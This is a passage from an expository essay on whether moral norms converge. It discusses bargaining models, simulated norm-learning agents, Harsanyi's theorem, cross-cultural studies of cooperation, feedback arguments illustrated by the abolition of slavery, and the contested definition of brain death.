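Fewer departures are enough to upset the unequal convention. If departures happen at random and with equal frequency on both sides, equal division prevails most of the time in the very long run. In a second paper from 1993, *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining*, Young proved a general version of this result for societies in which the same people sometimes take one side of a bargain and sometimes the other.

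However, the long run may be very long, because in a large population a third of all tenants will almost never hold out at the same time by chance. The condition about changing sides can hold for buyers and sellers, who may swap roles, but it fails in the cases that matter most to a critic of convergence, such as caste and sex, which people rarely change.

### Simulated agents that invent norms

Agents can come to agree on norms even if they begin with none. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes simulated agents that gather apples beside a river. The river gets dirtier unless someone cleans it, and apples grow back more slowly when the river is dirty or few apples are left. The agents assume that some set of shared rules exists, and they revise their probabilities for 68 possible rules by watching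 one another. They also lose something whenever they break a rule they believe in.

In one experiment, three agents started without established norms and tried out rules they were unsure about. Their average confidence in certain rules rose gradually at first. Then all three became confident of the same rules, although nobody punished anyone. But many of these were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "silly" norms, rules that serve no purpose.

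An earlier experiment suggests how such a rule can arise. A newcomer watched three agents that kept the river fairly clean, and wrongly concluded that there was a rule against moving when more than 55% of the river was dirty. The river never got that dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move under those conditions.

When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave three experienced agents five useful rules, such as an obligation on cleaners to clean the river and a ban on stripping the orchards, the group gathered more apples over time and far fewer fields dried up. But usefulness didn't determine which rules survived when new agents replaced old ones. Bans survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, because every agent displayed them all the time. Obligations tied to a particular role, including the vital one to clean, tended to die out even with lifespans of 600 steps, because newcomers had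 few examples to learn from.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the silly norms to the agents' built-in reluctance to break any rule they believe in. They expect better norms to emerge among agents that choose more strategically which rules to follow. They didn't test this, and the folk theorem gives a reason to doubt it. Strategic agents would drop a rule that helps none of them, but A would still have a strategic reason to keep the unequal arrangement above.

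### Harsanyi's theorem

None of these models requires a group to judge its norms by any consistent standard. If a group does, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 comes close to proving that the standard must be total welfare. It has three assumptions:

1. Each person ranks risky prospects consistently, in the sense laid down by the axioms of expected utility theory. We can then assign a number, a utility, to each outcome for that person, so that they always prefer the prospect with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
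2. The group's moral ranking of prospects obeys the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the group's ranking places them level. If someone prefers one and nobody prefers the other, it places the preferred one higher.

From these it follows that the group must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where U₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is a positive weight, and so on.

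An example shows why the utilities add up. Policy X gives Dora a utility of 1 and Emil 0, policy Y does the reverse, and policy Z gives each of them 0.5. If the group tosses a coin between X and Y, Dora and Emil each expect 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z. The third assumption then requires the group to rank the toss and Z equally. The second assumption makes the toss worth the average of X and Y. The group therefore can't value Z above that average, even though Z divides utility equally. Applying the same reasoning to every mixture of outcomes rules out everything except a weighted sum.

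This result is striking because none of the assumptions involves adding anything up. But people who care about fairness have reason to reject the second assumption. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond considered a case similar to having one dose of medicine for two equally sick patients. Many people think tossing a coin is fairer than simply giving the medicine to the first patient. The second assumption, however, implies that if the two outcomes are equally good, tossing a coin is no better than choosing either one directly.

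The theorem also does not determine the weights. If the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are utilities and A's count twice as much as B's, constant cooperation scores 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, the alternating arrangement scores 2 × 4 + 1.5 = 9.5, and letting A exploit B in every round scores 2 × 5 + 0 = 10. A group could therefore satisfy all three assumptions and still approve of A exploiting B.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He asked people to imagine choosing between societies if they had an equal chance of occupying each person's position. A rational chooser would then pick the society with the highest average utility. This gives the result the convergence argument needs, but only for people who already agree to be impartial. A may see no reason to agree.

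Even equal weights mean nothing until we can compare one person's welfare with another's. Utility numbers have no natural unit, so we could multiply all of Dora's by ten, divide her weight by ten, and leave every ranking unchanged. Dora's and Emil's preferences about risk don't determine how large a gain to Emil would make up for a given loss to Dora, so someone has to decide that. The economist Amartya Sen also objected that these numbers reflect which gambles people would take, which may not match how well their lives go.

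The theorem also assumes a fixed list of people and an agreed set of probabilities. Whoever draws up the list decides whether foreigners, future people or animals count. If Dora and Emil disagree about how likely a policy is to work, as people with different priors often do, there may be no ranking that satisfies all three assumptions.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They took seven such solutions from game theory and evolutionary biology and predicted that people everywhere would consider them morally good.

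Their evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies. They sampled 60 societies from six regions of the world, to reduce the chance that neighbours had copied one another. Searches by subject and keyword produced 3,460 relevant paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers judged whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The readers disagreed on about 13% of these judgements and discussed them until they agreed. The disagreements were about whether a paragraph expressed approval at all, and no reader saw approval where another saw disapproval.

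| Behaviour | Cases of approval | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 218 | 54 |
| Helping family | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 17 | 9 |

Of 962 moral judgements of the seven cooperative behaviours, 961 were favourable. The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one anthropologist, admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk respected property. Curry and colleagues found no society that condemned any of the seven behaviours overall, and no significant differences between regions in how often the behaviours appeared.

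Societies with more pages in the archive tended to show more of the seven values, so better records might have filled many of the gaps in the table. A gap therefore doesn't show that a society lacked the value. Fairness appears rarely in the table partly because the researchers counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute, and left out general praise for sharing.

So the study is strong evidence against the idea that anything can count as moral in some society. It is weaker evidence for the convergence argument, because it pools sources published between 1704 and 2009 and doesn't track change. The societies may have resembled one another in these respects all along.

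Knowing that a society approves of a value also doesn't tell us how it ranks that value against others. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure how strongly people held each value or what they did when two values clashed, though they had the impression that societies differed a good deal. Some put family before group and others put group before family, while some insisted on revenge and others put the unity of the group first. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, even before considering how people might combine them. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example of disagreement within a single tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right when it conflicts with his father's wishes.

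Even people who agree on a value can disagree about what it requires. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, two psychologists who also commented on the study, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other for a joint reward. Both players were in favour of fairness, but the one who did more work thought it fairer to divide the reward in proportion to work, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally.

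The method also gives little information about who benefits. Curry and colleagues' instructions to readers defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that forbade theft at home but praised raids on its neighbours would count as approving of respect for property. Taking revenge, siding with one's family in a dispute and going to war for one's group all counted as cooperation. Nearly every society recognised property, but societies differed in who could own what, and in some, people could own other people. A standard of shared well-being would have to rule out some of these practices.

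Critics also doubt that cooperation covers all of morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom mentions rules about sex and the treatment of the dead, and Smith and Kurzban mention the Hindu ban on killing cows. Curry and colleagues reply that many of these rules may turn out to concern cooperation. Marriage rules might reduce conflict over partners, for example, and cows might count as family. These ideas are testable, but if the definition of family can include cows, it's hard to imagine a norm that the theory couldn't accommodate.

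### Markets and fair offers

A second line of research asks whether people treat strangers more fairly where they trade more. In 2010, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues published *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, a study of 15 populations that ranged from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to townspeople in Missouri. People played three games for real money with anonymous members of their own community:

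- In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum, and the other has no say.
- In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything.
- In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker can pay to fine a player who makes a mean offer.

The researchers measured market integration by the share of a household's calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. Populations that bought more of their food made more generous offers. In the first two games, average offers ranged across populations from about a quarter of the money to about half. The statistical model predicted that offers in these games would be roughly 20 percentage points higher in a population that bought all its food and followed Islam or Christianity than in one that bought no food and followed a local religion. The predicted difference was about half as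 large in the third game. Markets and religion each accounted for part of the difference, although the link with religion did not appear in every game. People in larger communities were also more willing to punish low offers.

The convergence argument would predict this. As trade spreads, people deal more with strangers, and norms of fair dealing make that possible. The differences are also large, covering most of the range between the least and most generous populations.

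But the study compared only 15 populations, at one point in time. People may have learned to be fair through trade, or trade may have grown fastest where people already dealt fairly with strangers. Henrich and colleagues adjusted for differences in income, wealth and education, but they could not choose which populations had markets.

It is also unclear how much a low offer reveals about a population's morality. Hadza hunters share meat widely in camp, where everyone can see who has food and ask for some. An anonymous gift of money has little in common with that practice. People who buy and sell for a living may already have a rule for dealing with someone they can't identify. If so, the experiments would show that markets spread a norm for impersonal exchange, not that they make people fairer in general. That norm covers only the parties to a deal, so two firms that fix prices could follow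 it by splitting the proceeds equally, even if they overcharge their customers.

### A rule for every scale

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2026) goes much further than Henrich or Curry. He argues that certain simple norms should recur at every scale of organisation, including among civilisations that have never met. He starts from an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling. If two people have to meet in Paris and can't communicate, each looks for the place the other is most likely to choose, and many would pick the Eiffel Tower. Such an answer is now called a Schelling point.

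Critch imagines asking members of every kind of successful civilisation whether stealing is good or bad, when all of them know that they are trying to give the most common answer. By stealing he means taking resources from someone without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. His argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who makes plans needs to know which resources will be available, so it is easy to see why a civilisation would have norms against stealing.
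2. It is hard to see how a civilisation could flourish if it openly held that stealing is good, since everyone would have to spend so much on guarding what they had.
3. Intelligent beings would easily notice this difference.
4. Since each is trying to match the others, and expects them to notice it too, they will choose the answer with the simple argument behind it.
5. So the most common answer would be that stealing is bad.

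The first two steps apply to groups as well as individuals. Villages or nations that steal from one another have to use their harvests to build walls. Critch calls a norm scale-invariant if it helps at each of these levels, and he expects such norms to be common because they help larger civilisations to form.

Critch's conclusion is weaker than it may sound. "Stealing is bad" means only that stealing counts against an action, other things being equal. He also distinguishes recognising a norm from endorsing or obeying it. He grew up near communities where everyone knew that the expected answer about sex before marriage was "bad", and most people had it anyway. The conclusion also follows largely from the definition, as Critch partly concedes, since few would call it good to upset everyone's plans without permission.

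Relying on expected answers has another problem. A commenter on the essay points out that people in a dictatorship might find it safest to answer that an opponent of the regime should be executed. They can coordinate on that answer because they know who holds power, even if most of them privately think it monstrous. Critch could reply that no dictator rules all civilisations, but the norms people live under come from much smaller populations.

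Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubts that the question is universal. He imagines a civilisation of many agents that all serve one central intelligence. They would take resources from one another whenever that was efficient, since asking permission would waste time, and stealing might never arise as a moral issue for them. It matters to humans because we have separate interests and can gain at one another's expense. Critch replies that his thought experiment stipulates that everyone considers the same question, and that he arrived at stealing through a general study of boundaries between agents, not because people happen to care about it. Given that stipulation, Wei Dai's objection doesn't affect Critch's conclusion about how civilisations would answer the question, but it still applies to the idea that every civilisation would have a norm of this kind.

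For human societies, the more pressing objection concerns outsiders. One commenter argues that Critch treats two questions as one, and that a society of raiders would answer them differently. The raiders would expect wide agreement that stealing from members is bad and that stealing from outsiders is good. Critch replies that theft between groups is still theft, but at a larger scale, where it damages a larger system that both groups could belong to. Even so, he thinks many people might see stealing from outsiders as less wrong.

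The commenter accepts that scale could matter, but notes that laws are harder to enforce between groups than within them. The same calculation that sustained cooperation between A and B applies between groups. Raiders have a selfish reason to stop if their victims can retaliate or have something worth trading for, and if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other for long enough. If the victims are weak and have little to trade, the raiders can forbid stealing within their own group and still steal from the victims.

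## How people harmed by a norm can force it to change

People harmed by a norm are often better able to force change than victims of raiders are, because those who benefit from the norm depend on the work or obedience of those it harms. A plantation owner, for example, needs people to cut the cane. If those people can make the norm hard to maintain, they have a way to refuse it, which the convergence argument requires.

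### Railton's feedback argument

The American philosopher Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, compares the way societies learn with the way individuals learn what is good for them. Someone who neglects a real interest, such as sleep, tends to feel worse, and may change their habits without ever working out the cause. Railton thinks something similar happens when a society neglects the interests of some of its members:

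1. A social arrangement gives too little weight to a group's interests.
2. This creates a potential for discontent, whether or not anyone believes that the arrangement is unjust.
3. In favourable conditions, the group and its allies turn the discontent into pressure. It helps if they can organise, if repression weakens, or if they stop believing that change is impossible.
4. The pressure leads others to give the group's interests more weight.
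5. Norms therefore move closer to what people would rationally approve if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally.

Railton calls the standard in the last step social rationality and identifies it with moral rightness. This standard is very close to shared well-being. Like Harsanyi's sum, it requires comparing one person's gains with another's, and Railton assumes that well-informed people would largely agree on these comparisons.

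A neglected group may lose morale or stop respecting authority even if everyone believes that their society is just, and its members may conclude only later that the society is unjust. The argument therefore doesn't rely on persuasion. It also doesn't require rebels to want a new moral order. Railton cites social historians who found that long-suffering groups often rebelled only when someone threatened their customary rights. They wanted the old arrangement back, but their unrest helped bring about new arrangements that took more account of their interests.

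The fifth step is the weakest, because the pressure a group exerts depends on how much trouble it can cause, not on how much the norm harms it. In the earlier example of unequal cooperation, A averaged 4 points a round and would have averaged 3 on equal terms. B's resistance gives A a selfish reason to accept equal terms only if it lowers her score by more than 1 point a round. If she can suppress the resistance while losing only half a point a round, she does better by suppressing it.

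Railton accepts much of this. He says the same mechanism can also exclude interests that norms used to include. At most, he thinks one could in general expect an uneven trend, over the long run and without outside disturbances, towards including groups that have some ability to mobilise. In other circumstances, he would expect the opposite.

He also predicts that norms will approach his standard early where people have similar interests and almost anyone can harm anyone else, as with violence, theft and broken promises. They should lag where power is very unequal, as with slavery, caste and the treatment of women. This fits what Curry and colleagues found about property and slavery.

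### Slavery's injustice as a cause of its end

In *The arc of the moral universe*, the philosopher Joshua Cohen (1997) argued that the injustice of slavery contributed to its end. Blake (2012), in a review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, summarises his argument. Slavery was unjust because it was opposed to slaves' material well-being, autonomy and dignity. The same facts led slaves to resist, at great cost to their owners, and other people to object on moral grounds. Both responses made slavery harder to preserve.

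One objection is that the word "unjust" adds nothing to this explanation. Slaves resisted because owners whipped them, sold their children and took the product of their work, and a historian can report this without passing judgement. A defender of Cohen could reply that "unjust" names what these facts have in common, and so gives us reason to expect resistance to other arrangements that treat people in similar ways.

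Blake doubts that knowing an institution is unjust helps much in predicting how long it will last, because injustice may have very little effect on its survival. His example is economic inequality in the United States, which he considers unjust but which many low-income Americans vote against reducing. Slavery was also as unjust in 1600 as in 1800, so to explain why it ended when it did, we need to know what had changed.

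### How Britain abolished slavery

In the eighteenth century, British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than those of any other country. The captives resisted throughout, on the ships and on the plantations, but opposition within Britain became a mass movement only in the late 1780s. Most British people couldn't vote but could sign petitions, and in 1792 about 390,000 of them signed petitions against the slave trade. The House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled the measure.

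Meanwhile, in August 1791, slaves had risen in the French colony of Saint-Domingue. They and their allies defeated French, British and Spanish forces, and founded the state of Haiti in 1804. In the short term, the revolt hurt the British campaign against the slave trade, the opposite of what one would expect from the feedback argument. Defenders of the trade blamed reformers for the revolt and for the violence of the French Revolution, and mass petitioning stopped for years. Parliament did not ban the British slave trade until 1807, and the ban freed no one already enslaved in the colonies.

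Large revolts followed in Barbados in 1816, in Demerara (now part of Guyana) in 1823, and in Jamaica at Christmas 1831. In Jamaica, a Baptist deacon named Samuel Sharpe planned a strike for wages, which grew into an uprising of tens of thousands of people. Soldiers and militia crushed it within weeks, and the colonial authorities executed more than 300 people. Missionaries then toured Britain describing what had happened. The planters' allies lost seats in Parliament because of an electoral reform in 1832, and in 1833 campaigners delivered petitions with well over a million signatures. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act that August.

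The terms of the Act favoured slave owners over slaves. It freed children under six in August 1834, but turned most other slaves into "apprentices", who owed their former owners up to 45 hours of unpaid work a week for as long as six years. Parliament paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and paid the slaves nothing. The Act also excluded the territories of the East India Company. Apprentices protested and demanded full freedom, campaigners publicised floggings in Jamaican workhouses, and apprenticeship ended in 1838, two years early.

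Norms moved a long way towards social rationality, but each group's share of the settlement reflected its power. Slaveholders received compensation for losing their slaves, while the slaves received nothing for their years of unpaid work, which is inconsistent with counting everyone's interests equally.

### The economic explanation

Slavery may have ended because it was no longer profitable. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery had helped to finance Britain's industrialisation, but that the Caribbean colonies declined after the American Revolution. Tariffs that protected their sugar kept prices high for British consumers, so manufacturers who wanted freer trade had a reason to side with the abolitionists.

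In *Econocide* (1977), the American historian Seymour Drescher challenged this chronology. His trade figures indicated that the slave colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Britain had also recently conquered territory in Trinidad and Guiana with room for many more plantations. Drescher argued that the colonies declined after abolition, and partly because of it.

Drescher's evidence is a serious problem for Williams's account of 1807. His account fits 1833 better, when sugar prices were low and the planters had lost much of their influence. But low profits don't explain why so many people with no stake in sugar signed petitions, and slavery was expanding in Cuba, Brazil and the American South during the same decades. Britain's campaign against the slave trade was also expensive, costing nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years, according to a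 1999 estimate by the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape.

Economic change probably affected the owners' ability to defend slavery more than it affected whether other people objected to it. If so, the feedback argument could still be right, but resistance succeeded partly because the owners had grown weaker for other reasons.

### How protest changes beliefs

The feedback argument describes pressure on norms, but people can give in to pressure without changing their moral beliefs. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that protest can change beliefs too. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she uses "contention" for the many ways people complain about a rule, demand that others change it, and interfere with its normal operation. For slaves, this included breaking tools, leaving the plantation without a pass,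 and escaping.

Slaveholders in the American South claimed that their slaves were content and better off than wage workers in the North. Anderson says that many sincerely believed this, so argument did little to persuade them. But slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south and ask to become slaves. This was strong evidence against the slaveholders' claim, so actions, like debate, can expose bad reasons.

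Powerful people can be biased even when they oppose an injustice. The eighteenth-century French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once, but proposed to free slaves over several decades to avoid ruining their owners or the economy. Anderson sees racial bias in the difference. If Condorcet had defended it by saying that giving women the vote would not bankrupt anyone, he would still have been giving the owners' fortunes more weight than decades of enslaved people's freedom.

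Freed people also changed ideas about what freedom required. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, studies the labour systems that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. She concludes that freed people who contested the terms of their work won more freedom than they would have had under many white abolitionists' moral principles. In Jamaica, for example, many abolitionists expected freed people to keep working on the plantations for wages, but thousands left to farm their own plots.

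Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes that we can judge whether such a change is an improvement by looking at the process that produced it, without assuming that our present views are right. If the process reduced bias, or let people try out a new way of living, we have reason to think that the result is better. In the Prindle Institute interview, she compares this to a medical trial in which neither doctors nor patients know who is receiving the real drug. Such a trial can still give a wrong answer, but it deserves more trust than a doctor's impression.

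The comparison works less well for mass protest. Anderson takes organised opposition by hundreds of thousands of people as very strong evidence that not everybody could accept a rule. But many white southerners later organised to defend racial segregation, and their protests showed equally well that they rejected equality. A summary of another of her lectures, the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, notes that social movements can be reactionary as well as progressive. To tell the two apart, we have to ask what objectors lose under each rule, and protest alone doesn't show that.

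According to the same summary, John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", was deeply religious but captained slave ships without moral scruples. He came to look back on this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade. According to The New York Review of Books, however, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that people had condemned slavery, duelling and the binding of girls' feet in China long before anyone stopped, and that behaviour changed when ideas of honour did, rather than when moral beliefs did. The reviewer doubts that any single cause can explain such large events. If Appiah is even partly right, norms may depend on what brings respect, which may not serve everyone's interests.

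### Groups that cannot fight back

Plantation slavery in the Americas lasted for more than three centuries, and Railton mentions it as a brutal, long-lived arrangement that arose late in history. He can explain its survival by saying that repression was strong and slaves could not organise on a large scale. But if rebellion supports the theory and repression explains away every case without one, no evidence could count against it. Railton sees that the theory needs an independent account of when neglected groups can mobilise, and he points to historians who had begun to supply one.

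Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, gives some support for this. In the years before abolition in 1888, slaves left the coffee plantations of São Paulo in large numbers, and army officers asked the government not to make soldiers hunt them down. Slaves had been discontented and had escaped for centuries, but now it was easier to act on that discontent because more people would shelter them and fewer would bring them back.

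Some groups can never mobilise. Children have little power to disrupt anything, and future generations have none. Railton thinks these groups benefit only when other people come to identify with them, much as someone saves money for the person they will be at seventy.

Sympathy from outsiders can also change norms without any pressure from the victims, as it did for animals. Parliament passed a law to protect cattle and horses from cruelty in 1822, eleven years before it abolished slavery, and the abolitionist William Wilberforce helped to found a society against animal cruelty in 1824.

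Sympathy seems to achieve less when the change would be expensive. People slaughter roughly 80 billion land animals a year for food, and many American states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws. Slaves had sympathetic allies too, but they could also make slavery more expensive by resisting, which caged hens cannot do. A morality that responded only to pressure from those it harmed would leave out many whose well-being is at stake.

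### Security and surplus

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people extend moral concern beyond their own group mainly when they feel safe and have resources to spare. They think humans evolved to become more hostile to outsiders when they see signs of danger from them, such as violence, infectious disease or competition for scarce resources. The more inclusive moralities that develop in safer conditions can collapse if the danger returns or if politicians persuade people that it has.

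This is a problem for Railton, because unrest is itself a sign of danger. In August 1831, four months before the Jamaican revolt, a slave named Nat Turner led an uprising in Virginia. The state's legislature debated gradual emancipation, rejected it, and restricted black people's preaching and gatherings instead. Jamaica's planters were no more willing to make concessions, but Parliament had the final decision, and the British public, an ocean away, had nothing to fear from the rebels. Resistance may work best when it reaches people who can change the norm and don't feel threatened.

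Danger can also make norms more inclusive when a government needs new allies. French officials in Saint-Domingue freed the slaves in 1793, when Britain and Spain were attacking the colony and France needed soldiers, and the government in Paris extended abolition to its other colonies in 1794. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802 in colonies that France still controlled, and France abolished it for good only in 1848. The restoration fits Buchanan and Powell's claim that inclusive norms can be reversed, but the wartime abolition doesn't support the idea that such norms need security to arise.

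Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, names a wider range of causes of moral change, including social movements, moral and scientific insights, technology and the growth of groups. As societies grow, for example, they tend to extend the benefits of cooperation to more people, and scientific findings can discredit beliefs about differences between groups. He argues that social institutions preserve these gains, so they accumulate over generations. Social change is therefore biased towards improvement, though he thinks nothing guarantees it and there is no perfect state that all societies will reach.

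Institutions can preserve bad norms just as well. Property law passed slavery down from parents to children for centuries, while France's 1794 ban on slavery lasted eight years. Sauer answers that what passes from one generation to the next is not morally neutral. The feedback argument offers one reason this might be so. A norm that harms many people needs constant enforcement, which makes it harder to maintain than one that suits nearly everyone. That gives better norms an advantage where the people harmed can resist, but little or none where they can't.

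### How the bans spread

Around 1750, most large states allowed slavery at home or in their colonies, so their slavery laws were fairly similar. Abolition at first made these laws differ more. By the 1850s, Britain and France had banned slavery in their Caribbean colonies, while it still flourished in the American South, Cuba and Brazil. The laws then converged as the United States abolished slavery in 1865, Cuba in 1886 and Brazil in 1888.

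*The Social Epistemology of Morality* (Anderson, 2013) dates a nearly worldwide consensus against slavery to the nineteenth century, although some laws took much longer to change. Saudi Arabia banned slavery only in 1962, and Mauritania in 1981. Today it is illegal in virtually every country (The University Record, 2014). Comparing only 1750 with today would show a clear common direction but much less convergence, because most states already agreed in 1750, when they allowed slavery, just as most now agree in banning it, though the later agreement is far closer to shared well-being.

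Force, as well as argument, spread the norm against the slave trade. In 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and Brazil's parliament soon passed a law that effectively ended the import of slaves. British officials later used the suppression of slavery to justify conquests in Africa, on terms that the Africans concerned had not accepted. A powerful state could also use force to spread a bad norm.

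Chance mattered too. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that defeat in the American War of Independence made the British anxious about their reputation as lovers of liberty, and that opposing slavery became a way to restore it. Slaves had good reasons to resist regardless of the war's outcome, but if Brown is right, a British victory might have delayed abolition, perhaps by a long time.

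The bans also didn't settle what should replace slavery. Railton doesn't expect one set of norms to suit every society, because the same standard can call for different rules in different circumstances. Two countries could agree that nobody may own another person and still have very different labour laws. But it can be hard to tell a reasonable variation from an old injustice under a new name. Blake points out that after federal troops withdrew from the American South in the 1870s, white southerners brought back many of the features that had made slavery repugnant.

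Forced labour continues in countries where it is illegal. In 2022, the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, or about 3.5 in every thousand. The estimate covers all work that people do involuntarily and under threat of a penalty, not only the work of people owned as property. Private employers and other private parties imposed most of it, and migrant workers were at particular risk. Many of them work far from home, owe money to their recruiters, and fear deportation if they complain. Railton would expect discontent to produce little pressure under these conditions, even though almost every government already accepts the norm that these workers would appeal to.

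## How inventions and new concepts raise moral questions

Some moral questions are about old practices, such as slavery, which had existed for thousands of years before people began campaigning to abolish it. Others arise because an invention makes something possible for the first time. According to the complexity argument, such inventions lead to new concepts and rules, which then cause new conflicts. The history of brain death follows this pattern closely.

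### How ventilators divided the concept of death

Without machines, when a person's heart or brain stops working, the other soon stops too. The brain dies without the blood that the heart and lungs supply, and breathing stops without signals from the brain. As Clinton (2025) explains in *Defining Death Anew*, mechanical ventilation changed this in the middle of the twentieth century. A ventilator could keep air moving through the lungs, so the heart could go on beating after the patient's brain had permanently stopped working.

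Existing norms did not settle how hospitals should treat such patients. If they were alive, switching off the ventilator might be killing, and it was not until the Quinlan case of 1976 that American courts established that a family could stop treatment. If they were dead, the hospital was ventilating a corpse in a bed that someone else needed. Transplant surgery made the question more urgent. Surgeons follow the "dead donor rule", which forbids taking vital organs from a living person, but organs deteriorate quickly once blood stops flowing. A donor who was legally dead but still had a heartbeat would solve that problem.

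In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating irreversible coma as death. Its criteria included a flat brain-wave recording, no breathing without a ventilator, and no reflexes that depend on the brain stem, the part of the brain that controls breathing. The committee gave mainly practical reasons, citing the burden on patients and families and the cost to hospitals, and left most of the philosophical questions to others.

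The law took longer to recognise brain death. In May 1968, surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker without his family's consent, after he had suffered a brain haemorrhage in a fall. The family sued for wrongful death and lost in 1972, on the grounds that he had died when his brain stopped functioning. Kansas had passed the first law recognising brain death in 1970, at the request of a transplant programme. Other states followed with different wording, so by 1980 a patient could in principle be legally dead in one state but not in another.

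Philosophers and doctors disagreed about how much of the brain had to fail before a patient counted as dead. The philosopher Robert Veatch thought that permanent loss of consciousness was enough, even if the patient still breathed. Paul Byrne, a doctor who treated newborns, and two colleagues argued that the brain had to be destroyed, since nobody could prove that a lost function would never return. The Uniform Determination of Death Act (1980), a model law for states to adopt, took a position between these views. It counts people as dead if they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem".

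The Act does not explain why both conditions count as death. A presidential commission that backed it decided that a philosophical answer would reduce support for the Act. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues objected in 1982 that the law should define all death as death of the brain and treat a stopped heart as evidence of it. The commission's approach was more successful politically. Thirty-seven states have adopted the Act, and the others recognise brain death in some form. In Habermas's terms, the Act was a compromise rather than a consensus.

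### What the definition left unsettled

Some of the reasons later turned out to be wrong. Defenders of the Act believed that the brain holds the body's functions together, so a body would soon fail without it. But *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's article, says that bodies can survive for years after a diagnosis of brain death. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where people with religious objections can insist on the heart-and-lung definition, according to *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*. She was legally alive there until June 2018.

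The standard examination also tests for less than the Act requires. It checks for coma, missing brain-stem reflexes and an inability to breathe, but in some patients who meet these criteria, a part of the brain that controls hormones still works. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes several proposed solutions. One would let doctors declare death despite this activity, and another would define death as the permanent loss of consciousness, unaided breathing and brain-stem reflexes. Some doctors would abandon the concept of brain death.

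The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began revising the Act in 2020. In a survey of 41 organisations' views reported by NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, most medical organisations wanted the law to match medical practice. The National Catholic Bioethics Center, in *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, objected that a definition based on permanent coma would let doctors declare living people dead. The drafters could not agree and paused the work indefinitely in 2023, so the 1980 wording remains the model for state law.

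Some families now challenge a diagnosis of brain death before doctors can make it. In 2026, the parents of a two-year-old girl found unconscious in a hotel pool sued a Houston hospital to stop it from testing her for brain death. They said the test was against their religious beliefs, and Texas has no law that accommodates such objections, according to WTOP News' *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (2026). A judge temporarily blocked the test. The hospital asked 36 others about a transfer, but 35 refused and the other wanted the test done first. Her parents later moved her to Louisiana, and she died in August after doctors in Texas removed her breathing tubes, as reported in Associated Press' *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute is taken* (2026). The judge's order does not bind other courts, so Texas still has no general rule on whether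 families can refuse the test.

The case also showed that people who share a strong commitment to protecting life can disagree about when someone is dead. Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, supported the parents and holds that anyone with a heartbeat is alive. Another anti-abortion group, Texas Alliance for Life, took no position on the case but accepts the state's definition of death as medically sound.

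Countries also use different criteria for death. British doctors diagnose it from the loss of brain-stem function alone, so a patient with some activity higher in the brain could be declared dead in Britain but not under the American Act. Japan's first brain-death law, passed in 1997, recognised brain death only in people who had agreed in writing to donate their organs. A 2009 revision allowed families to consent if the patient had never refused.

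### Restarting a dead donor's circulation

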